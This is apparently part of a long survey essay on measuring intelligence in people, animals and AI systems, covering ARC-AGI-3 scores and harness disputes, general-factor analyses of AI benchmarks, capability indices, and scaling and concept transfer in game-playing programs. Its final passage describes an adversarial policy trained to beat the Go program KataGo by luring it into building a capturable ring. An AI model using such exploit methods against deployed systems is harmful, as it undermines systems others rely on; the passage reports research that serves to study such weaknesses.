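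*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another top-ranked entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four graphics processors for twelve hours, without internet access. Several copies of a language model write small programs that turn each "before" into its "after", and test them on the examples. Chollet suggested in 2019 that a solver might search for programs this way. But he thought researchers would first have to build a special language containing core knowledge, and considered that step critical to progress towards general AI. Frieder's system starts from a general-purpose language model instead.

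### Games without instructions

Chollet admitted in 2019 that the puzzles were too static. He wanted a test in which the solver could try things and get feedback, with a score based on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is close to that design. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules, the goal, or what the coloured shapes represent.

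About 500 members of the public played the games, and people could solve all of them, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The organisers set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who finished it. An AI system scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. At launch, the best AI models scored 0.26% (ARC Prize, 2026). By July, the best verified score was 7.78%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

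Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another. The difference lies in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Faisal gives these results for December 2026:

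| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on the GPT-6 Astra run that scored 62.7% and about $19,000 on the one that scored 99.9%, each for the whole set of games. With the model's reasoning turned off, the standard run cost more, nearly $50,000, and scored only 35.2%. Human players received about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed. The electricity to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, so the comparison depends heavily on which costs are included. Frieder reports that a smaller system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours.

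### What the results show about learning

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's staff found that once a model had worked out how a game operated, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had predicted that machines would still need more exploration than people even after they could win. Astra wrote itself notes in a shorthand it invented, recording where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

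This is good evidence that a machine can acquire a new skill from a human-sized amount of practice. It also bears on whether a language model still learns when its weights stay fixed, which Wang's definition left open. Frieder's system records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files while it plays, and nobody retrains it on the test games. In Chollet's formalism, a system's state is everything that feedback can change, so writing a note to a file counts as learning, just as changing a weight does.

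The action count covers experience but leaves out priors. Suppose the solution to a game is 1,000 bits long, and a person starts with 300 of them while a model starts with 700 because its training included many similar games. If both learn perfectly, the person has to get 700 bits from playing and the model only 300, so the model may well finish in fewer actions. But P + E is 1 for both, and GD cannot exceed the share of the solution that a system lacks at the start. Chollet's measure could therefore rate the model as less intelligent even if it plays more efficiently, because the person can score up to 0.7 and the model at most 0.3.

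Nobody knows the real figures. The winners of the 2025 competition trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by Chollet and colleagues, argues that AI reasoning was still limited by how well a model's knowledge covered the subject. Many of the 500 players must have played video games before, so people also bring more than core knowledge.

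Systems with very little prior knowledge provide a partial check. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that trained for an hour and a half on ARC puzzles alone. It solved 44% of the first version's public test but only 7% of the second's. A 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, later reached 35.69% on the second version's public leaderboard. Some of the skill therefore doesn't depend on training on internet text, though the best-scoring systems still start with far more prior knowledge.

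### Objections to the benchmark

In July 2026 OpenAI objected that ARC-AGI-3's standard test harness understated what its models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress long histories. The objection is reasonable, because a person who forgot her train of thought after every move and had only her notes would also play badly.

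ARC Prize answered that the standard harness compares all models through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but still expects a future general AI to succeed with the standard harness.

Chollet's definition can help clarify the dispute because it attributes intelligence to whatever does the learning, which can include the harness. Any advice about the games that engineers write into the harness then counts as a prior. Zeng and colleagues raised the score on the public games to about 99% without changing the models' weights, mainly by having the models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened. That is general advice about how to investigate anything, but people wrote it, and the human players got no such help. Zeng and colleagues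 also used another model or setting to rerun the games that had gone badly, and kept the better score.

Critics can also complain that the organisers change the test whenever machines pass it. Chollet answered a similar complaint in 2019. Like Wang, he argued that playing chess well is a sign of intelligence in a person, who had to learn the game, but not in a chess program. In his view, only skill at learning across a broad range of tasks demonstrates intelligence.

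Chollet suggested in 2019 that a program with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but warned that this might "prove fully incorrect". The small models trained from scratch are a problem for this idea, because they solve a good share of the puzzles but have no evident use for anything else. The large general models fit it better, since they also write software and prove theorems, but they could do much of that before they did well on ARC-AGI-3.

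ARC Prize says its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove the gap had closed, and it points out that the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. This position is consistent, and it implies that the gap would be closed if nobody could devise a task that people learn more efficiently than machines. Faisal reports that a fourth version, planned for early 2027, will test whether machines can come up with genuinely new ideas.

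### Beyond the human range

Chollet's definition can be applied to a new scope more easily than his test can. The formula doesn't refer to people, so a tester could apply it to puzzles in seventeen dimensions or routes through a million points. The tester would have to choose the tasks, assign each a value and set the required level of skill. Chollet says such values are subjective. His definition therefore applies to every mind that learns, but it can't be used to measure how intelligent any of them is until someone chooses a scope.

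People would score zero on tasks they can't learn to the required level of skill. That is a poor basis for comparing them with machines, and Chollet would not accept it, because he requires a level of skill that both systems can reach. On these tasks, the measure can compare machines only with one another.

If a machine got full marks on every test within the human range, the ARC-AGI-3 score could not distinguish it from a better one, because the score stops at 100% however few actions a player uses. Chollet's formula would still give a higher score to a machine that needed less information, but only up to a limit. Once a system absorbs everything that each example offers, P + E is about 1 by the time it has learned the whole solution, and more intelligence cannot extract information that isn't there. The formula also ignores speed, so a machine that learned a game in a second would score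 the same as one that took a year over the same moves. Chollet lists time, computation, energy and risk as things that other versions of the measure could include.

A tester would need harder tasks to tell which of two such machines learns better, and people could still help to set them, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, anyone with a calculator can check two proposed factors of a large number, even if only a machine could have found them. Priors are the greater difficulty. Chollet recommends comparing systems with similar priors because measuring prior knowledge is generally impractical, and core knowledge gives people and machines a common starting point that a tester can at least describe. Two superhuman machines with different training might have no such starting point, and the tester would then have to measure how much of each solution the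 machines already contained.

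## One scale or many: comparing the abilities of people, animals and AI models

Chollet's measure requires somebody to choose the tasks first, and a different choice can reverse a ranking. Realists about intelligence think a ranking can still be right or wrong, because people, animals and machines all have some amount of a single capacity. Pluralists think there are several capacities with no common measure, so no test could show whether a crow is more intelligent than a language model. Hundreds of AI models have now taken many of the same tests, and their results provide data on part of this dispute.

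### The desert ant

Ninell Oldenburg, Ruchira Dhar and Anders Søgaard define realism and pluralism in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*. Realism holds that all intelligence is one computational process, that science can discover this process, and that researchers can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralism denies all three claims. A researcher might also hold a mixed view, believing in a universal process but testing each ability separately because nobody has a test for the process itself.

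Oldenburg and colleagues' main example against realism is the desert ant, which looks for food on ground with few landmarks. It keeps track of how far it has gone in each direction and combines these distances into a straight route home. If it walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, it can run the 50 metres straight back to its nest. This method would work badly in a forest, where trees block the way and landmarks are plentiful. Oldenburg and colleagues conclude that realists must accept either that there is no universal best method or that the best method depends on the context, which undermines the claim to universality.

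Realists can accept the second option more easily than this suggests. Under Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality, the best program depends on the machine and the environment, but the same definition applies in every case.

A realist can also reply that ants and people use different means to solve the same problem, finding a good path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a description that human observers impose. In their view, the ant just follows chemical gradients that happened to serve its ancestors well, and ants and people face different problems because they are different agents in different surroundings.

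This answer suits an ant on a scent trail better than it suits the desert ant. If someone carries a desert ant 20 metres east just before it heads home, the ant runs to a spot about 20 metres east of its nest and searches there. An observer can predict that spot by assuming that the ant has stored a distance and a direction home, so the description is useful even though a person came up with it. But an ant can share one problem with people without sharing a general capacity with them.

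Pluralists and realists have a similar disagreement about octopuses, which do much of their neural processing in their arms. Pluralists take this to show that intelligence belongs to a particular body in particular surroundings. Realists reply that one process can be spread over several places, as when several computers share a calculation.

Pluralists also draw on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's work on ecological rationality, the idea that how well a rule of thumb works depends on the environment. Someone who has to say which of two foreign cities is larger can pick the one she has heard of. This works if large cities are in the news more often, but it would work badly for comparing the sizes of towns famous for their wine. A person who has heard of every city can't use the rule at all. Gigerenzer's work is good evidence that different minds should use different methods. However, psychologists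 judge all these methods by how often they give the right answer, so the work doesn't rule out a common measure.

Oldenburg and colleagues concede that pluralism has a drawback. If any way of thinking that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligence, every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest studying other properties, such as how efficient, innovative or dangerous to others a system is. But studying these properties also involves comparing systems, at least within a particular group of species. A more defensible pluralism would allow comparisons of specific abilities and deny only that they add up to an overall ranking. Whether they do depends partly on whether systems that are better at one ability tend to be better at the others.

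### What the g factor shows

In people they do go together, at least on mental tests. Spearman explained this in 1904 by a general factor, g. Factor analysis summarises such a pattern by finding a small number of quantities that account for most of the differences in scores. A closely related method, principal component analysis, finds the one weighted total that captures as much of the differences as possible. If there are K tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the share it captures is

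share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

For five tests, the share is 20% if they are unrelated (r = 0), which is equivalent to one test out of five. It rises to 52% at r = 0.4 and to 100% at r = 1, because any one test would then predict the other four perfectly.

According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), g typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's test scores. Independently designed sets of tests give versions of g that correlate above 0.95, and g helps predict how people do in education and work. Krakauer distinguishes this statistical pattern from the further claim that a single mental capacity causes it, such as the "mental energy" that Spearman proposed.

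The regularity doesn't prove the further claim, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent skills, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. With five such tests, a general factor would account for (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%, of the variance in scores, which is at the top of the human range. A psychologist who saw only the scores would therefore find a strong general factor even though the mind has no general ability.

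Abilities could also become correlated by helping one another grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. The two abilities would end up correlated even if they had nothing in common at the start.

Researchers have found a general factor in mice as well, but this doesn't give us a scale that covers both species. The factor in mice, like g in people, describes only differences within one species, and the differences between mice and people may not follow the same pattern.

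### A general factor in AI models

Krakauer applied the same method to AI models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, but only 42% of the possible scores were available. Eight benchmarks had enough scores for comparison, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82. Krakauer had complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single component accounted for 90% of the variation in these scores, far more than in people.

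An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They thought this factor reflected achievement more than intelligence, because the models seemed to rely on accumulated knowledge and showed little sign of reasoning flexibly about new problems.

Some of the 90% reflects the passage of time. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, later AI models tend to be better at everything. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the differences in scores, depending on the benchmark. When Krakauer subtracted this trend, the share fell to 77%, which is still high. But companies train their models on much of the same internet text and try to do well on the same benchmarks, so the models could have a strong general factor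 without having much else in common.

Krakauer also thinks the factor has weakened. The figures below are for models released in the same period, tested on the same benchmarks except for graduate-level science:

| Period | Models | Share captured by one component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
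| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation, as companies began to build models that reason at length or use tools. This is plausible, but the last figure comes from only four models. Krakauer also compared the results with 10,000 random reshufflings of the scores. In every group large enough to test, the first component was stronger than chance would explain, and a second component never was. The decline from 92% to 80% might also have happened because the later models were all good and scored nearly the same, which would leave less overall difference for a general factor to capture. Running and jumping ability would likewise be less closely related among Olympic finalists than in the general population.

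Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. After removing the factor from the five-benchmark data, Krakauer found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the average would be nearly the same without any trade-off, because a model can't be above its own average on everything, so subtracting its overall level makes its remaining scores roughly cancel out. If five tests have equal weights and the remaining scores vary equally, the average correlation must be exactly −1/4. More interestingly, competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). This suggests a hierarchy like the one psychologists find in people, with narrower groups of abilities below the general one.

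### One number for 179 models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and put models and benchmarks on a single scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, with σ(0) = 50%. The slope α controls how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

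The scale can compare models that have no useful test in common. An early model such as GPT-2 would get nothing right on a set of research-level mathematics problems, and a recent one would get almost everything right on an easy test of common sense. Neither test can show how far apart the two models are, but models of intermediate ability have taken both kinds of test, and their scores make it possible to put both on the same scale.

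The zero point and the size of the units are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one easy benchmark, but adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions the same. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, but calling it 1.66 times as capable would be meaningless, because that ratio depends on where zero is set.

The single number works surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. It also predicted the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by how long people need to do them. But Ho and colleagues write that they chose one number for simplicity and that it can't capture everything a model can do. Some errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used images, while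 some Gemini models did the opposite.

Such patterns matter because the formula gives each benchmark the same difficulty for every model, so the more capable of two models should score higher on every benchmark. Epoch AI, the research group where several of the researchers work, keeps an updated version of the scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. These gaps are small. In another Epoch publication, *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 overall, which is two points above Lee's figure and equal to Lee's overall score for Astra.

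### Uneven profiles

Larger differences appeared when Epoch gave models some of its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. In the first round, Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues think benchmarks overstate models' abilities because designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and companies sometimes train for the test.

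A month later, the successors of these two models were roughly tied at the top of the index, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Astra averaged 65% on real work, 17 points less than Fable. None of the six models in that round met the standard for an employee. The gap is a reason not to rely on an index to predict performance at a particular job, though it might come from a few tasks, since an average of 17 points across 11 tasks is less than two tasks' worth of marks.

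People and models differ much more than these two models do. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, collected 544 questions that most people should find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right over repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

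Repetition alone explains some of the fall. A person who got each answer right 97% of the time, with slips at random, would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once, and kept only those where a failure would seem absurd. Their test therefore shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use. The failures were much rarer in some models than in others, with the least consistent model scoring 18.6% and the most consistent 92.4%. So even these failures may decline as models become more capable overall.

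### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel expect uneven profiles to last. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they call a mind "familiar" to the extent that it thinks as we do, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. A mind can be familiar in what it does or in how it does it. An octopus is fairly strange to us, but like us it has a body, looks for food, and mates. An AI system has a different physical basis, a different history and no biological needs, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect it to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make.

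Chilson and Schwitzgebel use image-labelling programs as an example. Engineers can change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that had labelled it correctly now gets it wrong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments suggesting that such programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, although critics have taken the errors as proof that the program never understood what it was labelling. They add that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. One bizarre failure is therefore weak evidence that a system is unintelligent.

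They apply the same reasoning to success. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, the puzzle-solving that these tests measure may go along with a broader set of abilities, which is why a short test can be informative. But this is a fact about one species, so a language model's high score shows that it can solve the puzzles, and somebody has to check separately whether it has the other abilities. An employer might reasonably expect someone with an excellent physics degree to be able to count coffee mugs, but this expectation comes from experience with people.

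Their broader argument is that there are too many possible goals and environments to weight them all without being arbitrary. If one set of weights gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another set that is about as plausible will give a very different result. A newsletter's benchmark is a small example. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They chose the fields where they expect AI to have the most impact and deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite poor results in software engineering, but it was well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks.

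The argument is strongest when two systems have different strengths and about the same overall level. If one system does better than another at everything, it ranks higher whatever the weights are. Where abilities are closely correlated, as Krakauer found among AI models, most reasonable weights will also give similar rankings. We can conclude that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-2 without deciding how much chip design should count. So the variety of possible tasks doesn't by itself rule out a useful scale. The scale stops being useful when the systems' profiles differ a lot, which is more likely between a person and a machine than between two language models.

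### Tests for any system

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has tried to develop tests for people, animals and machines that don't depend on human standards or on what the test-taker is made of, a project he calls universal psychometrics. An ordinary IQ score compares a person with other people, but nobody knows which population an unfamiliar machine belongs to. Hernández-Orallo instead tries to derive a task's difficulty from the task itself, as he did for letter sequences in the C-Test.

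If tasks have difficulties, a tester can plot the share of tasks a system solves at each level. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, use this curve to define generality. In their notation, ψ(h) is the share solved at difficulty h, and

S² = ∫ (h − m)² ψ(h) dh

generality = 1/S

where m is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. S is small if the successes are concentrated on the easier tasks and then stop, and large if they are scattered across many levels.

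Suppose difficulties run from 0 to 8. One system solves everything up to 4 and nothing harder, and another solves half of the tasks at every level. Both solve half of the tasks overall, so an average score would not distinguish them. The first has S = 2.31 and a generality of 0.43, and the second has S = 4.62 and a generality of 0.22. The first is more predictable, because a user who knows a task's difficulty also knows whether the system will succeed.

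But the formula, as Dhar and colleagues write it, penalises ability. A third system that solves every task up to 8 has S = 6.53 and a generality of only 0.15, the lowest of the three, although it never fails. Measuring how abruptly a system goes from success to failure would avoid this problem, because the third system's curve falls as steeply as the first's.

Dhar and colleagues think researchers should measure generality and stop trying to measure intelligence. They note that the models that do well on ARC aren't always the ones whose answers people prefer. They also imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three sports and succeeds. The second prepares only for handball and badminton and fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands.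 The story assumes its conclusion, because a fitter person usually does play all three sports better. But it does show that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a single underlying capacity.

Any such test also needs a measure of difficulty that holds for every test-taker. Counting the mugs without steam is easy for a person but sometimes hard for a model that can answer graduate-level science questions. Hernández-Orallo can reply that complexity is a property of the task, however hard a particular system finds it. But the complexity of a picture depends on the language used to describe it, which is the problem Leike and Hutter found in AIXI. A language with a short word for "steam" makes the question simpler than a language that can only list the brightness of each pixel. Universal psychometrics therefore replaces dependence on a human population with dependence on how the task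 is described.

### When a scale carries over

A scale made for one population can fail badly in another, even if every measurement is accurate. Taller dogs tend to be longer and heavier, so a single number for size predicts a dog's height, length and weight fairly well. A four-metre python can weigh as much as a Labrador but is only a few centimetres high. It has no sensible place on a scale of dog sizes, because the scale relies on a relationship between these measurements that doesn't hold for snakes.

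To test whether an intelligence scale developed for one population also applies to another, researchers can check whether abilities correlate in the same way in both populations and whether the same tasks are easy or hard for both.

AI models partly pass the first check, since they too have a general factor, but people and models fail the second. Suppose people score 95% on questions about mugs and 10% on graduate-level science, while a model scores 80% and 95%. Under the formula that Ho and colleagues use, people have the higher capability based on the mug questions, but the model does based on the science questions. No single number for each can fit both results. Two numbers could, perhaps one for perception and one for academic knowledge, but then neither people nor the model would be ahead overall. Krakauer proposes something similar, with different kinds of mind occupying different parts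 of a space that has several dimensions. Such a theory could cover every mind with common measures, as realists want, without ranking them all in a single order, which pluralists reject.

Animals are harder to place, because a scale of this kind depends on shared tests and a crow can't take a test of general knowledge. Researchers would have to use tasks without words, such as remembering locations. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides seeds for the winter, can remember thousands of hiding places, so it would probably beat most people on that task. The species' position on the scale would then depend on which few tasks researchers happened to think of.

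Like the ARC-AGI-3 score, this scale has a ceiling, so if a superhuman machine got everything right, the scale could set only a minimum for its capability. Ho and colleagues already think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. Harder tests would extend the scale upwards, but researchers would have to check again whether the abilities correlate. A general factor found in today's language models can't rule out that two superhuman machines might differ as much as a python and a Labrador.

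## Systems that already outperform people: evidence from games and mathematics

Programs have outplayed the best people at chess and Go for years, and in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. No one has built a machine that exceeds people at everything. Still, researchers can use these systems to examine the old claim that our theories could not explain a mind superior to ours.

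The best-known version comes from Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected superhuman minds to bring about a point "where our models must be discarded", and a regime as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. He used the term weak superhumanity for a mind that only thinks faster than a person, and strong superhumanity for one that differs in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would arrive at any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life.

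Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen after superhuman intelligence arrived. The analogy with a dog is doubtful because people, unlike dogs, have theories of intelligence that could turn out to be wrong, and some of these theories are meant to apply to minds at every level.

### Expecting the win without foreseeing the moves

Anyone who could predict every move Magnus Carlsen was about to make could play those moves herself, and would then be as good as he is. A weaker player therefore can't predict all his moves. But she can be almost certain that he will beat her, and so can somebody who has never learned how the pieces move. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

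1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99.

Vinge's claim could mean that we can't predict what a superhuman mind will do, that we can't predict what it will achieve, or that we can't understand the principles by which it works. We already can't predict every move a stronger chess player will make, and this doesn't undermine a general theory of intelligence. Predicting what a mind will achieve is often easier, but only if we know its goal. For example, a spectator who thought the goal of chess was to lose all your pieces would expect the wrong player to win.

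### Does the curve break at the human level?

If intelligence worked differently above the human level, a program might stall on reaching that level, or suddenly pull ahead, as it trained for longer. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) looked for sudden jumps in performance at Hex, where two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins.

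Jones used AlphaZero, a method DeepMind developed for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, a search tries out the suggestions, and training adjusts the network to match what the search found. The program learns by playing against itself, without human games. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Copies saved at different stages of training then played one another, 1,024 games per pair. Jones set the rating of perfect play at zero, using a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

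On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training began flat, climbed in a nearly straight line and flattened out at perfect play. On the slope, each tenfold increase in computation added about 500 points, whatever the size of the board. The Elo formula turns this into results between two programs that are both on the slope:

| Training computation relative to the opponent's | Rating lead | Expected share of wins |
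|---|---|---|
| 2 times | about 150 | about 70% |
| 10 times | 500 | about 95% |
| 100 times | 1,000 | about 99.7% |

A very simple model behaves in much the same way. Each player draws one random number for each unit of computation it has, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice its opponent's computation wins two-thirds of games. Jones suggests that winning at Hex might likewise depend on having more strategies to choose from, but accepts that the similarity could be a coincidence.

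Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar regularities in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), researchers can use these scaling curves to predict which network size will play best for a given training budget.

Jones did not test people, but a good human player on the larger boards must be somewhere between random and perfect play, and the slope does not break at that level. A single theory would predict this, because it gives the human level no special role. A theory that puts a boundary between separate regimes at the human level would need other evidence for it.

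A smooth rating can hide a change of method, though, just as the best strategy in a resource-rational model can switch while its score hardly changes. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the program's knowledge of openings developed rapidly during one period of training, around the time many human chess concepts became detectable in its network. Jones also warns that the smoothness could be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules.

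Perfect play soon requires an impractical amount of computation. The minimum rose sevenfold with each step in board size. On a 9 × 9 board, perfect play took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, a 13 × 13 board would take about 300 days and a 19 × 19 board nearly 100,000 years. A machine could therefore be far better than every human player on a large board and still improve with more computation, so it would be short of resources in the sense of Pei Wang's theory.

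### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can't teach algebra to a dog, and if a superhuman program were as far above us as we are above dogs, we couldn't learn from it what makes it superhuman. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract new chess ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. Their study concerns only superhuman ability that comes from new knowledge or new ways of reasoning, not ability that comes from raw computing power.

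They treat a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each position. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with worse lines that it also examined.
2. Find a list of weights v, with few non-zero entries, for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each point along the lines. Here z⁺ is the network's activity on the preferred line and z⁻ its activity on a worse one. (For a concept that describes something to avoid, the inequality is reversed.)
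3. Keep the concept only if examples of it help another AI agent to learn.
4. Keep it only if it contains information found in AlphaZero's games and missing from human games.
5. Collect positions that call for the concept, and use them as puzzles.

Suppose the activity were only two numbers, (3, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 4) on the worse one. The weights (1, 0) would qualify because they give 3 and 1, but (0, 1) would not because they give 1 and 4.

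In one puzzle, most players would use a rook to continue the attack on Black's weakened king. AlphaZero moves its queen back to the first rank so the pieces can regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to solve puzzles before and after studying AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and that their comments suggested they understood its plans. The researchers think people start with fixed ideas about which concepts matter in which positions, whereas AlphaZero combines concepts more freely.

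The result is evidence against a complete barrier between human and superhuman chess. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the third step had discarded concepts that were hard to teach. The sample was also only four people, who may just have learned to look harder for quiet moves. The training also left out AlphaZero's search through thousands of positions, which adds to its strength.

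Evidence is mixed on whether chess networks represent human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many such concepts can be read from the trained network, although it never saw a human game and was not rewarded for human-like play. Goertzel's correspondence principle would lead us to expect this, since people and AlphaZero learned the same game. But in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that the early layers of another network, which plays at grandmaster level, encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, while deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but the drop could also have a more ordinary explanation, since a network that has already used a fact to choose a move no longer needs to keep it in a readable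 form.

Professional Go players have had a decade to learn from superhuman programs. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured the "tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They represent each position as a network of stone groups and contested areas, with stronger links between parts that affect each other more. Tension is the network's largest eigenvalue, which is high when many parts of the board depend on one another. If every link has strength 1, two linked groups have a tension of 1, three groups all linked to one another have a tension of 2, and four have a tension of 3.

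Tension in professional Go games was fairly steady until 2007, rose from 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019, after DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten a top professional. It has stayed high since, slightly below the level in games by the superhuman program Leela Zero. AlphaGo can't be the whole cause, since the rise began eight years earlier, when weaker programs were improving. Higher tension doesn't necessarily mean better play, because random moves produce more of it than Leela Zero does for most of the game. Cerioli and colleagues also found that people's error rate climbs as fights accumulate in the middle of a game, while the error rate of a mixed group of tournament programs seems to stay low. Professionals seem to have learned to enter the kind of position that programs favour without becoming as good at handling it. This would fit a theory in which people and programs follow the same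 principles with different resources.

### A hole in superhuman Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found that a superhuman Go program differs from a good player in more than strength. The team, led by Tony Wang (not the Pei Wang of the earlier sections), trained an attacker solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group by occupying the last empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

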